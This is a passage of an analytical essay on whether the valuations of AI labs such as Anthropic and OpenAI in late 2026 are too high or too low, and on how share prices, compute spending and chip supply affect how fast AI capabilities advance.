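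Any test of whether a market prices something correctly also tests the model that supplies the correct price. If the market price differs from the model's, either may be wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed," the Chicago economist Eugene Fama told Walker in *Eugene Fama*. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* uses the capital asset pricing model as an example. That model ties a share's expected return only to how strongly the share moves with the market. If some shares earn less than it predicts, investors may have overpaid, or the model may leave out something they value.

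A few markets avoid most of the problem. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, point to closed-end funds, whose holdings can be valued separately from the fund's own shares. A price of thirty times net asset value was therefore clear evidence that VCX was overpriced. Investors have no comparable benchmark for Anthropic's shares.

A lab's value may even depend on its price. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which the owners of AI save more as they get richer, which makes funding cheaper. High valuations can then help pay for the capital that later justifies them, and a loss of confidence alone can cause a crash. If the model is right, the same high price could be fair or much too high, depending on whether investors stay confident.

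### How many bets it would take

Anthropic's outcome will not settle whether its chance of a $50 trillion payoff was 5% or 2.5%. The payoff would fail to arrive 95% of the time in the first case and 97.5% of the time in the second, so its absence would give someone who started out undecided between the two almost no reason to change their mind. If the payoff did arrive, the same person should consider 5% twice as likely as 2.5%, which is still weak evidence.

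Telling a 5% chance of success from a 2.5% chance takes about 400 independent bets. On average, those bets would produce 20 successes if the chance is 5% and 10 if it is 2.5%. An observer who concludes "2.5%" after 12 or fewer successes and "5%" otherwise would be wrong 4% of the time if the true chance is 5%, and 21% of the time if it is 2.5%.

The largest count of new AI labs, Leonis Capital's 119, is far short of 400. The labs are also not independent, since they all depend on the same technology, chips and investors. Evidence about mispricing therefore has to come from what investors can observe before the payoff.

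### Five explanations for one price

Investors might pay a high price for an AI lab because they have soberly estimated its expected value, want to hedge against losing income to AI, or overweight a small chance of success. The price could also be high because investors disagree about what the lab is worth.

Suppose five investors with equal funds think a share is worth $40, $60, $80, $100 and $120, and their average estimate of $80 is correct. If there are only enough shares for two of them and nobody can sell short, the price can reach $100, because the other three investors can't push it down. The idea that optimists set prices when pessimists can't act goes back to papers by Edward Miller in 1977 and by Michael Harrison and David Kreps in 1978, according to Wang and Chen (2026) in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*.

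Harrison and Kreps showed that the chance to resell a share can push its price above even the optimists' valuations. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely next month. One investor will value a share at $120 after good news and $40 after bad news. Another ignores the news and will value it at $80 either way. Both think it is worth $80 on average. But an owner can sell to the first investor for $120 after good news and to the second for $80 after bad news, so both should be willing to pay $100 today.

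The fifth explanation is that people see a price rising, expect it to keep rising and buy to resell. Wang and Chen note that the part of a price that rests only on resale has to grow at the return investors require. If $0.5 trillion of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion price rested only on resale and investors required 12% a year, that part would have to reach $1.55 trillion in ten years. It would have to grow faster if buyers thought it might collapse.

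The table shows what each explanation predicts. "Open" marks a question that still needs an answer.

| Explanation | Later returns | Typical owners | Options that pay only after a huge rise | Response to news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sober expected value | Normal for the risk | Diversified investors | Cost what they are worth | In proportion to the change in the odds |
| Hedging | Low on average, high if AI displaces workers | People who depend on wages | Expensive | Price rises when displacement looks more likely |
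| Probability weighting | Low on average | People with few holdings | Expensive | Too strong while the chance is tiny, too weak later |
| Disagreement, little short selling | Low as more shares come up for sale | The most optimistic investors | Cheap relative to options that pay after a fall | Price falls when the supply of shares grows |
| Extrapolation and resale | Good at first, then a crash | Recent buyers and short-term traders | Expensive after a rally | Price follows its own recent moves |
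| Evidence by early December 2026 | Two weeks of Anthropic trading, too short to judge | Individuals and institutions both bought Anthropic; who holds most is open | Open | OpenAI's backers cut commitments as AI shares fell; the rest is open |

Hedging and probability weighting are hard to separate using returns and option prices, because both predict low average returns and expensive options. Share ownership is better evidence. If hedging explains the price, the people with the most to lose from automation should be the keenest buyers, yet many of them own few shares of any kind.

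Disagreement among investors is easier to test as an explanation for high prices, because its effect depends on the supply of shares. Few of Anthropic's shares were on the market, so a small group of enthusiasts could set the price. If they did, the price should fall when employees and early backers sell, whatever the news about AI. The evidence from VCX is ambiguous, because its price fell before its lockup ended and rose just afterwards.

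### What has followed sharp rises

Anthropic was worth $183 billion in September 2025, according to Peterson, so its valuation rose about eightfold in the fourteen months before it listed. That looks like a bubble, but Fama uses the word only for an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

Greenwood and colleagues studied American industries from 1928 to 2012. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years while beating the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases, the shares crashed by at least 40% within the next two years.

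| Industries after a sharp rise | Average return, one year | Average return, two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 21 that crashed | −5% | −42% |
| The 19 that did not | 21% | 46% |
| All 40 | 7% | 0% |

On average, the 40 industries did no worse than the market over those two years, so Fama was right about average returns. But the chance of a crash grew with the size of the rise. That chance was 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% after 100 and 80% after 150. The chance of another large gain did not grow with the size of the rise, though one might expect it to if investors were buying a longer shot.

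Knowing this would not have made it easy to profit from a crash. The industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before peaking, about six months after they met the test. Software met it three times. It returned 128% in the two years after August 1978 and 42% in the two years after October 1992. After March 1999 it gained 54% in the first year but lost 36% over the full two years.

Increasing volatility, heavy sales of new shares, a steepening price rise, and newer companies outperforming older ones helped to predict which industries would crash. Anthropic's $119.5 billion offering counts as a heavy sale of new shares. Revenue growth did not help to predict crashes in the American data. This weakens one defense of Anthropic's price, which is that its revenue grew about thirteenfold between August 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, faster than its valuation.

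Forty cases is a small sample, and several belong to the same booms, such as those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar pattern in 31 other countries, where 53 of 107 sharp rises ended in a crash. Both samples cover only industries with at least ten listed companies, so a single lab could behave differently. The results give good reason to expect a high risk of a crash in AI shares, but they do not establish that AI shares will earn less than the market on average.

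### Signs that prices are too high

OpenAI's trouble finding buyers is the most direct evidence of overpricing. It cut the size and valuation of its latest round because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that on 2 December the company was still struggling to close the round and its backers were still worried about the valuation.

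OpenAI is now seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would mean selling only 1.6% of the company. Investors who think a private company is overpriced can't sell it short, but they can refuse to buy. OpenAI therefore needed only a few enthusiastic investors, but it couldn't find enough of them at the $1.4 trillion valuation it first wanted.

There are less worrying explanations for the lower funding target and valuation. 金融界's *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (2026) reports that SoftBank, which invested $30 billion in OpenAI in March, was discussing only a few hundred million this time. But SoftBank had already put about $65 billion into OpenAI and might not want more at any reasonable price. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors also cut their commitments during a general fall in AI shares. The lower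 valuation is still 47% above the one from March.

The sales needed to justify these prices are another warning. Peterson tests valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which is somewhat below Anthropic's recent high. On his strict assumptions, the two companies would need combined revenue of $5.4 trillion a year within ten years, more than the $5 trillion he supposes the whole world might spend on AI software and services in 2036. On his generous assumptions, they would need $1.4 trillion. Terrats reports that Anthropic also gets nearly a quarter of its revenue from two clients and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. He adds that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months.

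Of 15 giant American listings, 11 were below their offer price after a year, but this is weak evidence that they were overpriced. If each had an even chance of being below its offer price, 11 or more would be about 6% of the time. Even a fairly priced long shot should usually lose money, as most tickets in the invented lottery do. A better test would compare the average return on all 15 with the market's return, because a few large winners could make up for many losers.

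Wang and Chen judge each part of the AI industry separately and describe the whole as a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They think prices are best supported at the leading chip and infrastructure companies, which have large revenues and high margins. They see the most danger in highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centers.

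Their classification rests on a review of published evidence, with no new estimates. It is useful because it shows what an investor would need to check. A data center's yearly revenue has to cover running costs, depreciation and a return on the money invested. A hypothetical data center that costs $100 billion and has to return 15% a year must earn about $32 billion a year on top of running costs if its equipment lasts six years, or $40 billion if newer chips make the equipment obsolete in four. Whether a price looks reasonable or like a bubble may therefore depend on how long the investor expects the equipment to last.

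### Signs that prices are too low

Anthropic is the strongest argument for buying long shots. Terrats names four venture investors whose stakes are worth more than ten times what they paid: Spark Capital, Factorial Funds, Sound Ventures and Menlo Ventures. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* also reports that at least four firms stand to make tenfold gains.

Anthropic's reported valuation of about $4 billion in spring 2023 now looks very low. Suppose the company would be worth either $1.5 trillion or nothing in late 2026, with half of it owned by later investors and staff. At a 12% discount rate, $4 billion was a fair price if the chance of success was about 0.8%. In hindsight, the real chance seems much higher.

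People talk about Anthropic because it succeeded, so its returns alone can't show whether AI labs were underpriced. If 100 funds each back a different lab, and each lab has a 5% chance of returning ten times the money and a 95% chance of returning nothing, the funds lose half their money on average. About five of them can still report a tenfold gain. A fair test would include every lab that raised money in 2023, including the failures, at the price investors paid then.

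OpenAI is a somewhat better example, because it was already the best-known lab in spring 2023, so an investor needed less foresight to choose it. Its valuation has since risen about fortyfold, before dilution. But the two successes depend on the same boom, so they count as little more than one bet. Terrats says that many venture investors stayed away in those years because the labs had no revenue and there were no similar companies to compare them with. That fits the idea that people sometimes ignore small chances altogether. If investors did underprice labs in 2023, they did so when few of them were thinking about transformative AI, which is no longer the case.

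Some people believe that markets still underrate how fast AI is improving. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument about low interest rates supports this view, although bond yields have other explanations. Heads of AI companies make much bolder predictions. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years. Dario Amodei expects millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner by about 2028. If either is right, almost any current price for a leading lab could be a bargain, provided its shareholders keep a good share of the gains. But both men run companies that raise money from investors who share these expectations, so their predictions are weaker evidence than forecasts from people without a financial stake.

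### What AI spending implies about growth

Companies' spending reveals something about their expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to work out how productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even.

The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so that $155 billion would just maintain a stock worth $620 billion. They then add up actual and expected investment from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion and includes an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027 alone. In their model, companies want capital in proportion to productivity. The investment has to bring the stock up to its new level and then replace worn-out equipment for three years, which gives

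productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

So the spending makes sense if the AI sector has become, or is about to become, 2.7 times as productive. That alone would raise American output by about 5%. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Output added by AI | AI's share of the economy |
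| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The weighted average is an extra 26% of output. Only the first row follows from the spending. The other two depend on the 50%, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Even 5% is a lot compared with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, which is based on the tasks AI can do.

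Managers can also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that was slow to arrive. A race in which the winner takes most of the market can also lead every company to invest as if it will win. When Wachter and Wachter apply the formula to each company separately, the required productivity multiple ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. They also acknowledge that cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, may invest too little.

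The spending is partly circular as evidence about the labs, because their high valuations may be causing some of it. The estimate for Amazon in 2027 relies on large commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's chips, and the labs pay for such commitments partly with money from their investors.

Faster growth might also raise share prices by less than one would expect. In an extreme case considered by Wachter and Wachter, AI makes up nearly the whole economy, and investors with a risk aversion of 3 demand about 3.7 percentage points more a year for owning a share of the economy, mostly because the future has become so uncertain. In the earlier worked example, a three-point increase in the discount rate, from 12% to 15%, raised the implied probability from 5% to 8%.

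### Comparing the price with forecasts

Wachter and Wachter also cite two forecasts of when AI will match or outperform people. In March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected artificial general intelligence around 2028 and saw a 75% chance of it by 2031. Four years earlier, their median date had been about 2060. In a survey published in 2024, 2,778 AI researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037, roughly the horizon of the worked example.

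These percentages are far higher than the 5% implied by Anthropic's offer price, but the 5% is the chance that AI transforms the economy and Anthropic's shareholders end up with $50 trillion. The table separates the chance that AI transforms the economy from the chance that Anthropic is the big winner if it does, and keeps the example's other assumptions. It also assumes that if AI transforms the economy and Anthropic is not the big winner, Anthropic is worth the same as in the ordinary outcomes.

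| Chance of transformation within ten years | Value today if Anthropic then has a 1 in 10 chance of winning | Value today if it has a 1 in 3 chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 30% | $1.1 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 75% | $1.8 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

An investor who treats the Metaculus forecast as a forecast of transformation should consider $1.5 trillion cheap if they give Anthropic more than a 7% chance of winning. Under the researchers' forecast, the threshold is about 18%. Serious forecasts are therefore consistent with values from well below the market price to three times that price, and whether the price is right depends as much on who keeps the gains as on when the technology arrives.

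The comparison probably makes the shares look cheaper than they are. An AI can match people in every test without quickly changing living standards, because companies need time to reorganize around it. The table also values a dollar equally in every outcome, which overstates the shares' value if AI would make their buyers rich and understates it if AI would make them poor.

### A separate answer for each kind of claim

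Pre-product labs are probably overpriced at their headline valuations. Part of the excess would exist whatever the odds of success, because headline figures value every share at the price of the newest investors' protected shares. Valuations also tend to be too high because people overweight small chances like the labs', fund managers gain more from big wins than they lose from failures, and skeptics can't sell short. Even so, the newest investors didn't necessarily overpay for their protected shares, and one enormous success could make the labs a good investment as a group.

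The evidence does not show that Anthropic's $83 offer price was too high or too low. A very profitable software business could justify it, and so could a modest chance of transformative AI. But the shares rose from below $83 to $123.20 in little more than a week, and it is hard to think of news that would have made the company worth about 50% more. At least one of those prices was probably wrong, though nobody can yet tell which.

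OpenAI looks more likely to be overpriced than Anthropic. Its investors pay more per dollar of revenue, its losses are much larger, and it has had trouble selling even a small stake. This is only a comparison of the two companies, because a low chance of a very large payoff could still justify a price of $1.25 trillion.

For diversified firms, the long shot is too small a part of the share price to matter much. If Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had been worth only half of the $135 billion it reported in 2025, Microsoft's shares would have been overpriced by less than 2%. Suppliers such as Nvidia face the more ordinary risk that orders will fall. Wang and Chen warn that a few customers account for much of the demand for AI chips, and that customers may order twice what they need during a shortage. Investors who assume that those orders will continue could overpay for Nvidia without considering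 transformative AI at all.

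## How do valuations change the pace of AI development?

When a company sells overpriced shares, the buyers lose money and the company keeps it. An AI lab will probably spend much of that money on computing and researchers, so mispricing can change how soon powerful AI arrives.

### From share price to capability

Suppose Anthropic's shares were worth $69 when it sold them for $83. Selling them at $69 would have raised about $99 billion instead of $119.5 billion, so overpricing brought in about $20 billion extra. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's growth, reports in *Data Insights* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a year of computing costs about $87 billion, and the extra $20 billion would pay for almost a quarter more.

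Labs use some of their computing power to serve customers and the rest for research. Researchers use their share for training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and for experiments, which are smaller runs that test ideas. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and more experiments help a lab find better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

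A high share price also helps a lab in ways that bring in no cash. Staff take part of their pay in shares, so a higher price lets the lab hire the same researcher with fewer shares. Suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic's computing commitments, which according to PYMNTS run for about a decade, grew by about $377 billion between September and November. That was more than three times what the company raised from its listing and the private sale alongside it. Cloud companies build data centers on the basis of these commitments.

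A lab whose shares are cheap can sell more of them. At $69, Anthropic could still have raised $119.5 billion by giving up about 9.5% of the company instead of 8%. Its owners would have kept a smaller share, but the company could have bought the same amount of computing power. Valuations affect the pace of AI only if labs raise less, or spend less, when their shares are cheap.

### Which companies need a high share price

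*When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) studies when undervalued shares lead companies to cut investment. In a hypothetical case that follows the paper's model, a lab can spend $10 billion on a project that will be worth $11 billion. If its shares sell for 80% of what they are worth, it must sell shares worth $12.5 billion to raise the money. The existing owners would lose $2.5 billion on the sale and gain only $1 billion on the project, so they do better to drop it. A rival that already has $10 billion in cash would go ahead whatever its share price.

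In the model, overpricing never causes too much investment, although underpricing can cause too little. If the lab's shares sell for 25% more than they are worth, it gains $2 billion by selling $10 billion of them. It still has no reason to spend the proceeds on a project that costs $10 billion and is worth $9 billion, because it could buy Treasury bills instead.

That conclusion probably doesn't hold for AI labs. Baker and colleagues note that it can fail if a company has to do something concrete with the money to justify selling shares. Investors who buy a lab's shares expect the lab to spend the money on computing power, and they would be disappointed if it put $100 billion into Treasury bills.

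Baker and colleagues ranked companies by how much they depend on selling shares. Dependent companies tend to be young, with little cash, a lot of debt and good investment opportunities. Investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices in the most dependent fifth as in the least dependent fifth. Share prices also reflect real news about a company's prospects, so the difference could mean only that young companies respond more to news. They therefore looked at returns over the following three years. High investment was followed by lower returns, especially among dependent companies, as one would expect if some of them had invested while their shares were overpriced.

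OpenAI clearly depends on investors. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is three times what it spent in 2025, and more than its revenue even at the third quarter's annual pace of $40 billion. Anthropic depends less on investors for its current bills because its revenue nearly covers its costs, but it could not have promised $895.4 billion without expecting much more revenue or capital.

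The big technology companies used to pay for data centers out of profits, but that is changing quickly. 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) reports S&P research on Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Analysts expect the five to invest $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, and to invest more than their operating cash flow in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2028. In the latest round of results, analysts raised their investment forecasts for those three years by $189 billion and their cash flow forecasts by only $102 billion.

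According to a Morgan Stanley report described in 董 (2026), *AI“资本局”*, Google cut its share buybacks from more than $60 billion a year to zero and sold $50 billion of new shares in the second quarter of 2026. Google could cut back elsewhere if its share price fell, so it depends on investors far less than OpenAI does. But even some of the most profitable companies in the world now have to compete for outside money to build their next data centers.

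### How many months the money buys

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that growth continues, a change that multiplies sales by m moves the whole path forward by

months = 12 × ln(m) ÷ ln(2.5)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If overpricing adds 30% to spending and all of it becomes computing power, m is 1.3 and the world reaches each level of sales 3.4 months sooner.

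| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Spending 10% higher from now on | 1.2 months sooner |
| Spending 30% higher from now on | 3.4 months sooner |
| Sales halve once, then grow as before | 9.1 months later |
| Growth slows from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year | A hundredfold increase takes 11.4 years instead of 5.0 |

The last row matters most because a lower growth rate adds to the delay every year. Growth can also slow without a crash. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs projection that annual AI investment will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. Epoch AI estimates that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power bought each year would grow about 1.5-fold annually. But spending in 2027 looks likely to exceed the projection, since Morgan Stanley expects the big cloud companies alone to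 invest more than $1.2 trillion.

A 30% increase in AI investment is probably at the high end of what overpricing could cause. Epoch AI put total AI investment in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year. If that figure is 30% higher than it would be at fair prices, overpricing accounts for about $230 billion of it. OpenAI's March funding round and Anthropic's listing together raised about $242 billion, so almost all of that money would have to result from overpricing. A 30% increase is more plausible if high valuations also encourage cloud companies to build more.

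Epoch AI's estimate counts new chips. Older chips keep working, so the total stock of chips responds more slowly. If overpricing raises sales by 30% for one year, the stock is 18% larger at the end of that year than it would otherwise have been, which puts it 2.2 months ahead. If sales then return to their old path, the lead shrinks to less than a month after another year.

A boom followed by a bust can leave AI development behind where it would have been without either. If sales are 30% above their normal path in the first year and half their normal level in the second, the stock ends up 23% smaller than it would have been, which puts it 3.4 months behind. The second year's loss is larger than the first year's gain because the market would have grown so much by then. Overpricing could therefore delay AI if it makes a later collapse in spending likely enough.

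### Shortages of chips and power

Extra spending speeds up AI only if it buys extra computing. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. If spending and prices both rise by 30%, buyers get no more computing. If spending rises by 30% and prices by 14%, buyers get 14% more computing, and the gain in the table falls from 3.4 months to 1.7.

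Shortages seem likely to continue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Electricity is also limited. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centers' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. If chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would rise almost a hundredfold over the same five years. AI data centers will take an increasing share of the electricity and chips will use it more efficiently, but that may not be enough to power so many chips.

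Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a project's computing power adds about a year between starting the project and releasing a product. Extrapolating OpenAI's recent growth gives a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Higher valuations could speed up some of this work by paying for overtime or costlier generators, but they couldn't get a chip factory built in a few months.

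A single lab can escape these limits for a while by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. If two labs started with a combined 20% share, and that share grew by a third each year, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than chip supply. For the next few years, valuations may therefore affect the leading labs' computing power much more than the world's.

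### More computing, somewhat faster progress

Pejic writes that in frontier AI, "cash often translates linearly to model quality". Most models of AI research use a weaker relationship. In both *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and the economist Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress.

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed that takes 18 months. By the same equations, a lab with 30% more research computing throughout would take about 16.6 months, and a lab with half as much would take about 22. These are small effects for such large differences in funding, but computing keeps doubling every six months in the scenario, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen if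 that growth slowed.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine that case. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. At 50% reliability it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their theory, a model's time horizon depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Labs improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate g, then

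growth of time horizon = η × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here η measures how strongly the time horizon responds to better-used compute, λ measures how much experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. All three are constants, so halving g also halves the growth of the time horizon. If growth in the labs' research computing slowed from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold, a time horizon that had doubled in seven months would take about 16 months to double.

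Whitfill and colleagues then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending plans, in which computing growth slows from about 2028. They projected that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows to seven years for 80% reliability because more of the progress toward that goal has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The supporting evidence is limited. Across models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory requires, though the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models. The theory also assumes that only compute limits algorithmic research, so AI that does researchers' work would not speed that research up.

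METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) drops that assumption. METR is an organization that evaluates AI models. In its model, research output is proportional to

(L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is the number of researchers, f is the fraction of their tasks that AI can do, and C is computing power. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the researchers concentrate on the remaining 1%, which multiplies their effective labor by 100. With α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, near the middle of the ranges METR uses, this raises research output only about 2.5 times. Multiplying computing power by 3.7 would do the same. Automated research therefore makes money less decisive without making it unimportant.

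METR assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and at a slowing rate after that, yet its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. By then, much of the progress comes from better software. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly more tasks are automated as models improve.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes an even simpler extrapolation, with no term for money. One of its forecasters estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading labs twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to about 20 times normal speed. At that rate, full automation is roughly 21 months away. The trend could fail if computing growth slowed, and the group's full model does include computing. But if the extrapolation is anywhere near right,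 a fall in valuations would have little time to slow development, because the labs have already bought or ordered much of the computing they will use over the next two years.

### What earlier booms produced

Investors lost a lot of money in earlier booms, but some of what they paid for was useful. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared startups that got their first venture money in hot markets, when funding was plentiful, with startups funded in quieter times. The hot-market startups were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and patent citations.

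Companies that were funded in hot markets and survived stood out, which suggests that those markets did more than let in worse companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that plentiful money makes experiments cheaper, so investors try stranger ideas. Even the most experienced venture firms did so. This finding is the best argument for the money now going to pre-product labs, many of which are trying methods that the large labs have neglected.

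In *Misvaluation and Corporate Inventiveness*, Ming Dong, David Hirshleifer and Siew Hong Teoh found that overvalued listed companies spent more on research and produced more patents, which were also more original. Most of the extra research spending did not come from selling shares. Managers may share their investors' optimism or want to please them, in which case a high share price can speed up research even at a company that needs no outside money. This weakens Baker and colleagues' distinction between companies that depend on selling shares for funding and those that don't.

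In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Valentin Haddad, Paul Ho and Erik Loualiche studied American patents from 1926 to 2010. A valuable new patent usually reduces the market value of the inventor's competitors. During bubbles, investors valued new patents more highly, and competitors lost less value. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among investors, each of whom backs a favorite and worries too little about its rivals. Investors could similarly value several AI labs at prices that make sense only for the eventual winner, and each lab could raise money at those prices.

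The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s left behind useful equipment. Global Crossing, which had laid fiber-optic cables between continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion in debt. A Singaporean company later acquired 61.5% of it for $250 million. The cables still worked, and the new owner could sell capacity cheaply because it had paid so little. Much of the internet's later growth used fiber that earlier investors had paid for but no longer owned.

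AI data centers would leave less behind than fiber networks. Fiber can carry traffic for decades, whereas an AI chip may be obsolete in four to six years, so chips left idle through a three-year slump would lose much of their value. The buildings and power connections last longer, and Microsoft recently extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. AI investment is also larger relative to the economy. Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that it averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a higher average than for investment in railroads, highways, telecommunications, canals or electrification.

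### If valuations fall

OpenAI would probably be the first large lab to run short of cash. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore. Revenue grew by about $3.3 billion over the same period, but costs grew by around $4 billion. The $11 billion OpenAI had raised by early November would cover roughly one more quarter of losses at that rate, though it also has money left from earlier rounds. Pejic calls its position a "down-round trap" because a stock market listing would probably value it below the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking from private investors, and would bring in less cash when it needs more.

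Anthropic could keep going for longer. The money it held in mid-2026 and what it raised in November came to about $250 billion, more than three times its computing commitments for the next twelve months. A lower share price alone would not stop any of that computing. A fall in revenue would be more dangerous because customers can leave at any time while the bills are fixed, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Pre-product labs vary more in how long they could last. One with a few dozen staff and billions in the bank could keep going for years if it gave up plans for a large training run.

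Debt spreads the damage beyond the labs. According to Morgan Stanley's report, the big cloud companies' debts and lease obligations have reached $770 billion. Their share of new investment-grade bonds from American non-financial companies rose from 2% in 2025 to 19% in 2026. Together with Nvidia and Broadcom, they have also made more than $3.1 trillion of commitments that do not yet count as debt, mostly promises to rent buildings or buy equipment. A credit-rating executive warns in EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) that public information understates the exposure.

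Chip suppliers have begun using their own credit to help AI labs get chips. Nvidia and Broadcom have each set up companies that sell bonds, buy chips with the money and lease the chips to labs that have no credit rating. If a lab stops paying, the company resells the chips, and the supplier covers part or all of any shortfall. For example, if bondholders are still owed $7 billion when a lab defaults and the chips sell for $4 billion, the supplier owes up to $3 billion. This arrangement lets financially weak labs get more computing power in good times, but it makes downturns worse, because labs are most likely to default when AI spending is falling, which is also when used chips are cheapest and the supplier is selling fewer new ones.

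If a company that owned AI chips defaulted, a new owner who bought the chips cheaply would keep running them as long as customers paid more than the cost of power and maintenance. Even if chip sales stopped growing, the stock of computing power would rise by about 90% in the next year and nearly 50% in the year after, ignoring chips that wear out. Labs that survived a crash might therefore find computing power unusually cheap.

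Share prices can also fall without investment falling much. In a discussion on Todd's newsletter, a commenter argues that a crash would slow AI by disrupting investment growth and discouraging people from joining the field. Another participant agrees if investment stays low, but points out that stocks can crash while companies with steady revenue keep spending. This argument was stronger when the cloud companies' cash flow covered their investment.

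Estimates of the delay range from about a year to more than a decade, mostly because they make different assumptions about growth in computing power. A comment in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that a burst bubble might leave the models of 2031 with a third of the computing power in optimistic projections, a delay of about 14 months at 2.5-fold annual growth. Another forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that growth in training compute will slow to a third or a quarter of its present rate once labs can't afford to keep multiplying their spending. Matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. This forecast assumes a limit to what investors can pay, but not a crash. Both posts treat computing power as the main source of progress, so they probably overstate the delay if AI takes over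 much of the research.

### Is faster better?

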